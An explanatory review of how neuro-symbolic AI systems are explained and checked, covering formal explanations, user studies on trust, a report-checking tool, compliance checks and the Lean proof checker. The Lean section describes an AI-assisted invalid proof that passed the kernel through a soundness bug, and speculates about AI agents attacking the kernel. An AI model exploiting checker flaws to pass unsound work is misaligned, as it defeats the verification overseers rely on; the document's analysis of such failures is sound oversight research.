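In a system that combines a network with written rules, a complete explanation has to cover both parts. In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) first find a minimal set of concepts that forces the system's final decision under the rules. They then find a minimal set of pixels that forces the network to output each of those concepts.

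In their example, a network reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and a rule checks whether the first is greater. The answer is no, and the first digit of each number is enough to guarantee this, because a three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4. The explanation can therefore leave out the other four digits. A solver then finds which pixels force the network to read the images of the two first digits as 0 and 1.

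Paul and colleagues tested this on several tasks, including comparing binary numbers, checking strings of digits against a pattern, and finding the length of the shortest path in a Pac-Man maze. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time to compute it. The "nearby changes" guarantee covers brightness changes of up to 30%, or 20% for the maze.

| Method | Two 4-digit numbers (6,272 pixels) | 10-digit string (7,840 pixels) | Maze (10,000 pixels) |
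|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, guaranteed for any change | 1,130 in 2 min 25 s | 1,422 in 2 min 42 s | 1,617 in 8 min 13 s |
| Two steps, guaranteed for nearby changes | 607 in 2 min 10 s | 742 in 2 min 18 s | 1,033 in 10 min 4 s |
| Rules explained exactly, network by SHAP | 1,242 in 1 s | 1,570 in 1 s | 1,728 in 1 s |
| SHAP on the whole system | 459 in 21 min | 435 in 26 min | 456 in 20 h 46 min |

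SHAP applied to the whole system gave the smallest explanations, but it scattered them over every digit and every cell of the maze. The two-step explanations used about three of the ten digits in the string and four or five of the maze's 25 cells. Paul and colleagues dismissed the scattered explanations as making no sense, but they judged them by appearance and did not use the solver to check whether SHAP's pixels were sufficient.

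Splitting the task makes the exact method computationally feasible. The digit network has only two hidden layers of ten units and reads each image separately. The purely neural systems that Paul and colleagues trained for the same tasks were too large for the solver. The method doesn't apply as it stands to a network that processes a whole street scene at once, because the pixels behind one concept could affect another concept.

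For a car that detects each object separately, the first step might show that the label "pedestrian" was enough to guarantee the decision "stop". This explanation is faithful to the rules but, like any trace of them, cannot show that the network mistook a shadow for a pedestrian. The second step could expose the mistake, because the pixels that guarantee the label "pedestrian" might lie on the shadow. A person would still have to recognise the shadow, since the solver proves only that these pixels are sufficient for the label.

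The explanation also depends on the order in which the solver frees the pixels. If it starts at the top left, most of the remaining pixels lie towards the bottom. Paul and colleagues therefore free dark pixels and those near the edge first, because they expect the bright pixels near the centre to matter. This makes the explanations look more sensible, but partly because the order reflects the researchers' expectations about which pixels the network should use.

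## Studies with people, and how rarely they are done

A solver can prove which pixels were enough to make a network output "pedestrian", but it takes an experiment with people to find out whether that helps a driver or an engineer. Such experiments can measure four outcomes, and an explanation may improve one without improving the others:

- Understanding: people can read the explanation and work out what follows from it.
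- Predicting the model: people can say what the network will do in a new case.
- Better decisions: people get more cases right with the system's help.
- Justified trust: people accept the system's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

### How few studies test people

*Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning. Of these, 79 (29%) extract rules or other symbolic descriptions from a trained network, 71 (26%) inject knowledge during training, and 123 (45%) use hybrid systems that reason with symbols as they run. The review calls studies with human subjects scarce and evaluation practices uneven. The reviewers recorded how each paper evaluated its method, but they do not give the number of studies with human subjects.

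The review has 37 case studies from ten fields, including healthcare, finance and robotics. Each has a note on the evidence reported, such as "Human-readable reason sets" or "Concise descriptors suited for audits". None of the entries mentions a result from an experiment with people, though some of the original papers may contain one. Readability is mostly treated as a property of the output that needs no testing.

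The shortage may be smaller than the review suggests. The review included only papers from leading AI journals and a list of conferences that has none of the main ones on human-computer interaction, where researchers often publish user studies. Stan and colleagues report that dropping this filter did not change their qualitative conclusions. They also used a program to pick 535 varied papers out of 3,749 for closer assessment, so their percentages describe a sample. Some of the 273 papers, such as one on filling in missing parts of images, have little to do with explanation, so nobody would expect a user study in them.

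Brandon Colelough and William Regli's 2025 review of neurosymbolic AI put 28% of its 167 papers under explainability and trustworthiness. The review grouped these papers by topic, so a paper can belong to this group without including a study with people.

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) describe seven ways to explain Bayesian optimisation, a statistical technique for finding good settings for a machine, and say that only one included tests with people. They say user studies are rare in explainable AI generally because of the cost and effort involved.

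Paying participants need not cost much. Chakraborty and colleagues paid 225 people $3.70 each, or about $830. For *VisionLogic* (2025), Geng, Jiang and colleagues paid 465 people $2 each, or $930. These sums leave out the researchers' time and the recruitment website's fees. Both teams recruited members of the public online, and radiologists or loan officers would be much more expensive and harder to find.

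### Reading rules and working out what follows

The oldest experiments in this area test whether people can use a set of rules correctly. In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues asked people to answer questions using decision tables, decision trees or lists of rules. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and most found them the easiest to use. All these formats can express the same logic, so the layout alone made these differences.

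An explanation's length also affects how well people can use it, but the effect depends on what makes it longer. In experiments reported by Isaac Lage and colleagues in 2019, people used rules to predict an answer, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change to the input would change the answer. Defining new concepts within the explanation hampered people more than repeating the same variable.

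This result complicates the common advice to group related conditions into higher-level concepts. Stan and colleagues suggest such grouping, citing the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can hold only about seven items in working memory. But if a program invents the concepts, readers first have to learn them. "Emergency vehicle" is a helpful shorthand because drivers already know what it means. A label such as "risk group B", defined two lines earlier, may be harder to use than the conditions it replaces.

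The trees that Roberto Confalonieri and colleagues built with an ontology fit this explanation, since an ontology's concepts come from the subject matter. In their experiment, people understood these trees better than ordinary ones extracted from the same kind of network. The researchers measured how accurately and quickly people answered, and how understandable they said the trees were.

People can understand an extracted tree without understanding the network it approximates. Suppose there are two possible answers, people apply the tree correctly 90% of the time, and the tree agrees with the network in 90% of cases. If the two kinds of error are independent, people will predict the network correctly 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A simpler tree could be easier to apply but agree with the network less often, so an experiment that tests only how well people read the tree might favour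 one that is a worse guide to the network.

This problem does not arise when the system being described is made of rules. In Vatsa and colleagues' study of people reviewing access policies, no neural network made the decisions, which may partly explain the large gain in accuracy they measured.

### Predicting what a network will do

Geng and colleagues tested prediction directly. Their method, VisionLogic, starts with the features that an image network passes to its last layer. For each image, it finds a small set of these features that is enough to reproduce the network's answer, and turns each into a true-or-false statement by comparing it with a threshold. It then blurs parts of the image and draws a box around any region where blurring makes a statement false.

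The experiment followed a procedure that Julien Colin and colleagues developed in 2022. Participants studied 5 example images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for 7 other images shown without explanations. They repeated this with 10 examples and then 15. Different groups saw the examples with no explanation, with a simple heat map, or with boxes from VisionLogic or one of two older methods, ACE and CRAFT. Each person did one of three tasks: finding a bias in a network that distinguished huskies from wolves, working out an unfamiliar strategy for otters and beavers, or understanding a network's mistakes about two kinds of fox.

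The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| Heat map | 63.0 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| ACE | 68.7 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| CRAFT | 60.5 | 89.4 | 78.5 |
| VisionLogic | 85.3 | 98.1 | 83.8 |

VisionLogic's boxes clearly helped people find the bias. On the otters and beavers, people did significantly better with the boxes than with ACE or CRAFT, but the gain over no explanation could be due to chance (p = 0.16). That comparison involved only 18 people with the boxes and 22 without, and those without already scored 89%, which left little room for improvement.

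On the fox task, every group given an explanation scored lower than the group without one. These differences could also be due to chance, but there is no sign that any of the methods helped. This is discouraging because the task was about the network's failures, which people who oversee a network most need to anticipate.

The experiment is also weaker evidence for symbolic explanations than VisionLogic's name suggests. The true-or-false statements determined where the boxes went, but participants saw only the boxes, so the results cannot show whether reading a rule would have worked better or worse than seeing a picture.

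### When an explanation improves decisions

Chakraborty and colleagues showed people rules and measured how well they performed a task. The 213 participants operated an imaginary egg cooker with six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An optimiser recommended values, some of which were wrong. Participants had five attempts to correct the settings and produce a soft-boiled egg, and after each attempt they learned whether the egg was undercooked or overcooked.

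Each participant cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one. The explanation showed which settings to keep and which to change. It took the form of rules, a bar chart or ordinary sentences, with 71 people for each format.

| Outcome | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs cooked correctly | 29% | 54% |
| Self-rated understanding of the machine (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 3.70 |
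| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Trust questionnaire (total score) | 58.6 | 61.2 |

People succeeded almost twice as often with an explanation and found the task less demanding, although they had more to read. But the eggs without explanations always came first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. To limit this, the researchers gave each egg different settings so that people couldn't reuse an old answer, but people could still learn things like how strongly each slider affected the result. A group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how much people improve with practice alone.

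The explanations also contained much of the answer. For the ostrich egg, the optimiser recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8, a starting temperature of 32 °C and a yolk temperature of 63 °C. One explanation was an instruction to choose a ratio between 0.6 and 0.7, a starting temperature between 32 and 34 °C, and a yolk temperature between 61 and 62 °C. The correct values were 0.7, 34 °C and 62 °C, at the top of all three ranges. A participant could follow this advice without learning why the optimiser had gone wrong. The experiment therefore shows that accurate instructions help people, but it provides less evidence about the value of giving them reasons.

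The paper's title claims that format doesn't matter. The tests found no significant difference between rules, charts and sentences, but that doesn't show that the three are equally good. Individual success rates varied so much that a comparison between groups of 71 could easily have missed a difference of less than about 15 percentage points between two formats. Huysmans and colleagues did find that format mattered, but their participants had to work through the logic themselves, while the egg cooks only had to pick out a few ranges.

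The optimiser was also not a neural network. Its explanations came from a method called TNTRules, which groups similar combinations of settings and turns each group into a rule that gives a range for every setting. Industrial machines can have more than 25 settings, and rules that long might be much harder to use.

### Trust without better decisions

In the egg experiment, trust and success rose together, so some of the extra trust was probably deserved. Chakraborty and colleagues report no evidence of over-reliance, noting that in 44% of successful cases people had tried values outside the suggested ranges. But over-reliance means following bad advice, and the experiment could not test for that because the explanations were always truthful.

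A 2021 study by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested a system that gave people advice on managing diabetes, some of it wrong. The system explained its advice with a rule, with an example, or not at all. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But people seemed more likely to follow advice that came with a rule or an example, even when it was incorrect, and neither kind of explanation led to better decisions than advice without one.

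A short calculation shows why researchers need to measure these outcomes separately. Suppose a decision has two options and the system's advice is right with probability a. If people accept right advice with probability p and wrong advice with probability q, their share of correct decisions is:

a·p + (1 − a)·(1 − q)

Suppose the advice is right 80% of the time. Without reasons, people accept 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, so they decide correctly in 70% of cases. With reasons, they accept 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, so they decide correctly in 80% of cases. The reasons improve their decisions only to the level they would reach by accepting all the advice without reading it.

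If the system then moves to harder cases, where its advice is right only half the time, people without reasons still score 70%, while those with reasons drop to 65%. Researchers who tested only the easier cases would have recommended showing the reasons, and missed that people who saw them were twice as likely to accept a wrong answer.

Non-symbolic explanations can have the same effect. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear formula, and only some of them could see how it worked. Seeing a short formula made people better at predicting its output. But people who could see how the formula worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The explanation described the formula exactly, so unfaithfulness cannot have caused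 the problem.

Stan and colleagues discuss this result alongside a review by Tomáš Kliegr and colleagues, which covers twenty cognitive biases that can distort how people read rules. For example, people may fix on a number in a rule, or favour rules that confirm what they already believe. A rule that says "refuse if income is below $30,000" may make that threshold seem meaningful even if the program chose it only because it happened to separate two groups in the training data. Stan and colleagues suggest adding messages that flag unusual cases, where the model is more likely to be wrong.

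Making an explanation easier to read can make it less accurate. Chakraborty and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers turned heat maps into sentences. People found the sentences more helpful than the heat maps, but the sentences were less faithful to the model. Researchers who asked people only which version they preferred would therefore choose the less faithful one.

### What a decisive study would compare

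None of these experiments tests a complete symbolic layer in use, where a neural network detects concepts, written rules act on them, and a person relies on the result. A decisive study would have to separate the layer's effect on the system's answers, which it can improve by blocking or repairing bad ones, from its effect on people's decisions, which it can improve by giving reasons. If one group used a plain network and another used a network with a filter and a trace of its rules, either effect could explain a difference between the groups.

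The researchers could avoid this by giving the groups the same cases and the same answers, and varying only the explanation:

| What people receive | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| The case alone | Shows how well people do without the system |
| The system's answer | Shows the effect of the answer without reasons |
| The answer with the layer's actual reasons | Tests the symbolic explanation |
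| The answer with equally long reasons taken from another case | Shows whether any official-looking reason has the same effect |
| The answer with the important inputs highlighted | Shows whether logical reasons work better than a picture |

A second experiment could then switch the filter on and off while leaving the explanations unchanged.

The cases would have to include different kinds of errors. In some, the network should misread a concept, so that the trace lists a pedestrian where there is only a shadow. In others, the concepts should be right but the rule wrong, as when the ordinary stopping rule delays an ambulance on an emergency call. A trace might make rule errors obvious but concept errors more convincing, and averaging the results for both would hide this difference.

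Participants should also be able to correct the system. Unlike the simulated user in the experiments by Koh and colleagues, a real radiologist might choose the wrong concept to correct, or overrule the network when it was right. To test control through rules, researchers could describe a change in the system's behavior, let participants edit the rule to produce it, and check whether the system then behaves as described.

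Measuring justified trust would take many wrong answers. Suppose people catch 40% of the system's errors when they are shown no reasons, and researchers want to detect a rise to 55% when reasons are shown. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, they would need about 170 wrong answers in each group, and more if each person judged several of them. If the system were wrong in 5% of cases, each group would need about 3,400 randomly selected cases to include that many errors. Adding errors would reduce the number of cases needed, but participants might notice that the system was unreliable and become more suspicious than they would be at work. Researchers could run the study at two error rates to see how much this changes the result.

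## Evidence from systems in use

A system in daily use handles cases that nobody selected, and someone has to deal with every warning it gives. The published accounts cover systems ranging from a report-writing program that a German engineer helped develop to Lean, the proof checker that AlphaProof and LeanGuard use.

### A report writer for damaged medical devices

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that drafts reports on damaged medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. The researchers developed it with a sworn expert witness, who has a duty of confidentiality and so cannot send case files to a cloud service. HAIMEDA therefore runs on a desktop computer, using versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the researchers trained further on 899 old reports.

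Before the model writes a chapter, a set of logical rules checks that the expert has supplied enough information. To describe the damage, for example, HAIMEDA needs one of two combinations:

- the device's type, serial number and category
- the device's category, a description of the damage and the party involved

If neither is complete, HAIMEDA doesn't call the model. If the expert's text contains a safety-critical term, another rule requires a failure mode and a risk class. Minor omissions only produce a warning.

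After the model writes the chapter, HAIMEDA compares the draft with the source material to find invented or missing content. It compares dates, numbers and identifiers exactly but allows for different formats, so 03.11.2024 matches 2024-11-03. It compares whole statements by combining five measures of similarity. The expert then reviews the discrepancies and must sign off the report.

Sigloch and Benzmüller ran each check 100 times on test material that included planted errors and deletions.

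| Check | Method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Logical rules | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

The 100% means that the rules detected every missing requirement. A wrong serial number would still pass a rule that only requires one to be present. The comparison of dates and numbers is also exact, but it missed 17% of the invented values, probably because the patterns did not match every value in the text.

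These figures all measure recall, the share of errors that a check catches. The paper doesn't report precision, the share of warnings that are justified, although the tests included correct statements. If a draft contained 1,000 values, 30 of them invented, the check would catch about 25 of the invented ones. If it also flagged 5% of the correct values, it would raise about 49 false alarms, so about two in three warnings would waste the expert's time.

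The input rules took less than 20 milliseconds on average, while checking the statements in a chapter took 16.6 seconds. Sigloch and Benzmüller timed the expert on three reports with HAIMEDA and three comparable ones without it. With HAIMEDA, writing took half as long and document research took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. Overall he saved 30% of the time, not counting site visits and phone calls. He gave the system a usability score of 62.5 out of 100, a little below the usual average of about 68.

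The time saved is only a rough indication, because it is based on six reports and one expert. The saving also reflects the whole system, including the language model that writes the text. The researchers did not test HAIMEDA with its checks switched off, so the checks' share of the saving is unknown. They also did not assess whether the expert accepted the model's text too readily. The paper doesn't report whether the finished reports contained fewer errors, which is the main purpose of the checks.

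### Amazon's checks in service

AWS has named several users of Automated Reasoning checks, the service that left 85% of valid answers unconfirmed in the laboratory test by An and colleagues. According to AWS's *Amazon Logistics case study*, Amazon uses the checks to review proposals for installing electric-vehicle charging points. The system extracts engineering values from each proposal, and the checks compare them with rules drawn from Amazon's technical specifications. *PwC and AWS Build Responsible AI with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock*, the companies' own article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes a system they designed for electricity companies, in which the checks verify how an AI model has classified a power cut.

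PitCrew, which automates work for financial firms, reports that opening a client account now takes 10 minutes instead of three to four hours of retyping. Marketing posts that used to wait three days for a compliance review now clear in 30 seconds, according to AWS's *PitCrew case study*. The car maker Lucid Motors cut the time its financial forecasting takes from weeks to less than a minute, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, another repost from AWS.

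These figures come from the seller and its customers, and they measure speed. Much of the gain must come from the software that fills in forms and writes forecasts, which would be just as fast without a checker. A marketing post spent most of its three days in a queue, so a second human reviewer might also have shortened the wait considerably. None of the figures shows how many errors the checks caught or how many good outputs they held up.

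The marketing example also shows a limit on what rules can cover. AWS's own article, reposted as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), warns that the checks need precise rules and are unsuitable for subjective decisions. A program can check whether a post includes a required disclosure, but American rules for brokers also require communications to be fair and balanced, which is a matter of judgement. An independent reviewer could estimate how often posts that fail this standard pass the checks by reading a random sample of those that cleared in 30 seconds.

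### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

Proof checkers are the strongest case of an output filter in regular use. The proof checker Lean represents each mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if n is even, then n² is even" works like a function. Given 4 and a proof that 4 is even, it returns a proof that 4² is even. Lean rejects this result as a proof that 5² is even because the types do not match.

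A small program called the kernel makes this comparison for every step. Mathematicians and AI models seldom write the steps out in full. Instead, they use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof or fill in routine parts. According to the Lean Language Reference, each tactic has to produce a complete proof object for the kernel to check. If the kernel works correctly, a faulty tactic can waste time but cannot make a false theorem pass.

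Two projects in 2026 showed how much an AI system can achieve when such a filter checks its output. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 11 days, they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The researcher in charge gave only occasional instructions about priorities. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which.

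The second project dealt with finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Mathematicians had proved that their list of these groups was complete, in a proof that filled about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom reports that its staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used a different route for that theorem in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

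Few other filters have such favourable conditions. Lean receives exact text, so it avoids the errors that come from interpreting camera images. A rejected proof harms nobody, and the agents can try again as often as their budget allows. By contrast, when a filter in a car rejects a steering command, the car still has to act within a fraction of a second.

### Whether Lean proved the right statement

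Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a, b and c from Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no valid proof of it can exist.

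A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because the weaker statement can still be proved and the mistake may go unnoticed. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems among them that come with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

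Lean's developers recommend a program called comparator for proofs that nobody has reviewed, including those written by AI. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof has exactly the same statement and definitions, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used the statement in Mathlib, a library that human experts check, and the proof needed only Lean's three standard axioms.

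The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check in this way, because the statement has to define every group on the list. Buzzard estimates that the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines in a library written by AI. He has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. His reasoning makes sense for many errors. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false. But an error that added an extra group, or made a definition too broad, could leave the claim true and provable.

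### When the checker itself is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

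The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Using two independent checkers is a sensible precaution, but somebody has to keep both up to date. The bug also affected comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

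By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that the compiler that builds con-leche could still contain a bug. The developers therefore also ship a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to share the fault. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so the extra safety adds little time for a library of that size. Projects with tens of millions of lines are still difficult for the independent checkers.

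Joachim Breitner, the new checker's main developer, has not yet seen an AI agent attack Lean's kernel without being told to. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) recounts how mathematicians turned to the checker in November, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared.

### A complete record that nobody can read

A Lean proof is a complete trace, since it contains every step that the kernel checked. But someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read the Fermat proof and more than four years to read the classification. Running the check can also be difficult. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

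According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard called the formalisation an extraordinary achievement but said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true and how the argument went. Anthropic also holds that a formal proof should not replace an explanation for human readers, and it published a written walk-through alongside the code. A student would want the walk-through, but the kernel does not check it.

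### False alarms and overrides

People can ignore a filter that only warns them. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of these overrides were reasonable because the alerts did not matter for the patient. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of irrelevant warnings may also dismiss an important one. The software applied rules to doctors' orders rather than to a network's outputs, but users could also ignore HAIMEDA's warnings if too many of them were false.

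Engineers can add another rule to reduce false alarms, but that rule may create a new danger. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a rule then delayed braking by one second. Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake unnecessarily.

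The board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. The case also shows how the parts of a hybrid system can fail together. Even a perfectly enforced rule to stop for pedestrians would not have helped Herzberg, because the software never identified her as a pedestrian, and the rule that did apply delayed the car's reaction.

Rules also need maintenance. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, argue that symbolic parts let engineers implement regulatory changes immediately, without retraining the network. The edit may be quick, but the street-scene models that Bortolotti and colleagues tested became less accurate when the traffic rules changed, because they had learned the concepts incorrectly. Guo and colleagues selected 150 papers on auditing such systems in medicine, finance and other high-stakes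 fields. Each paper had to propose or evaluate a design but did not have to describe one in use, so the survey is mainly a guide to what such systems could do.

### What the law asks of the records

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness and many medical devices. Four of its requirements bear on rule traces:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
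- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and help users to interpret its output and its logs.
- Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Article 86 lets people affected by certain significant decisions ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

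The Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The current consolidated text gives the date that applies to a particular system.

A rule trace could be part of the log, but it would not satisfy these duties alone. Suppose a bank's network gives an applicant a risk score of 0.34, and a rule refuses anyone above 0.30. The trace "refused because the score exceeded 0.30" is accurate. To investigate a suspected fault, the bank would also need to know what data the network received, which version was running and whether an employee overrode the result. The trace also lacks the information about the system's accuracy that Article 13 requires, and it does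 not explain why the score was high, which an applicant would probably want to know first.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit when the applicant is entitled to them. Under the regulation, failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. A bank whose only rule compares a neural network's score with a threshold would therefore need another method to explain the score, and that explanation might not reflect how the network computed it.

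More detailed logs can conflict with confidentiality. Sigloch and Benzmüller designed their system to log its decisions without recording sensitive content. This protects patients, but an investigator who found "identifier mismatch" in the log would need the case file to tell whether the model or the check was wrong.

### What a log leaves out without a comparison

A filter's log lists the outputs it blocked but doesn't distinguish the errors it let through from correct outputs. Suppose a filter blocks 200 of 10,000 outputs, and staff agree with 150 of those decisions. Its precision is 75%, but its recall, the share of all errors that it blocked, is unknown. To estimate recall, staff could check a random 490 of the 9,800 outputs that passed. If they found five errors, the filter would have missed about 100 in all, and its recall would be about 60% (150/250). With only five errors in the sample,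 the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 40% and 80%.

An attentive expert might have caught the same errors unaided, so even a good estimate of recall would not show whether the filter improved the final result. HAIMEDA's developers could test this by running the checks on every chapter but showing the warnings for only a random half of the chapters. A second expert, not told which chapters had shown warnings, could then count the errors in the finished reports. The comparison would also show whether the warnings account for the longer final review.

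Comparing the months before and after an organisation installs a filter gives much weaker evidence. The organisation may change its model or train its staff at the same time. It may also install the filter just after an unusually bad month, in which case errors would probably have fallen anyway.

Randomized comparisons are harder to justify where a missed error could kill someone. Engineers can instead replay recorded journeys and calculate when a filter would have stopped the car, but they cannot tell from a recording whether the driver behind would have braked in time.
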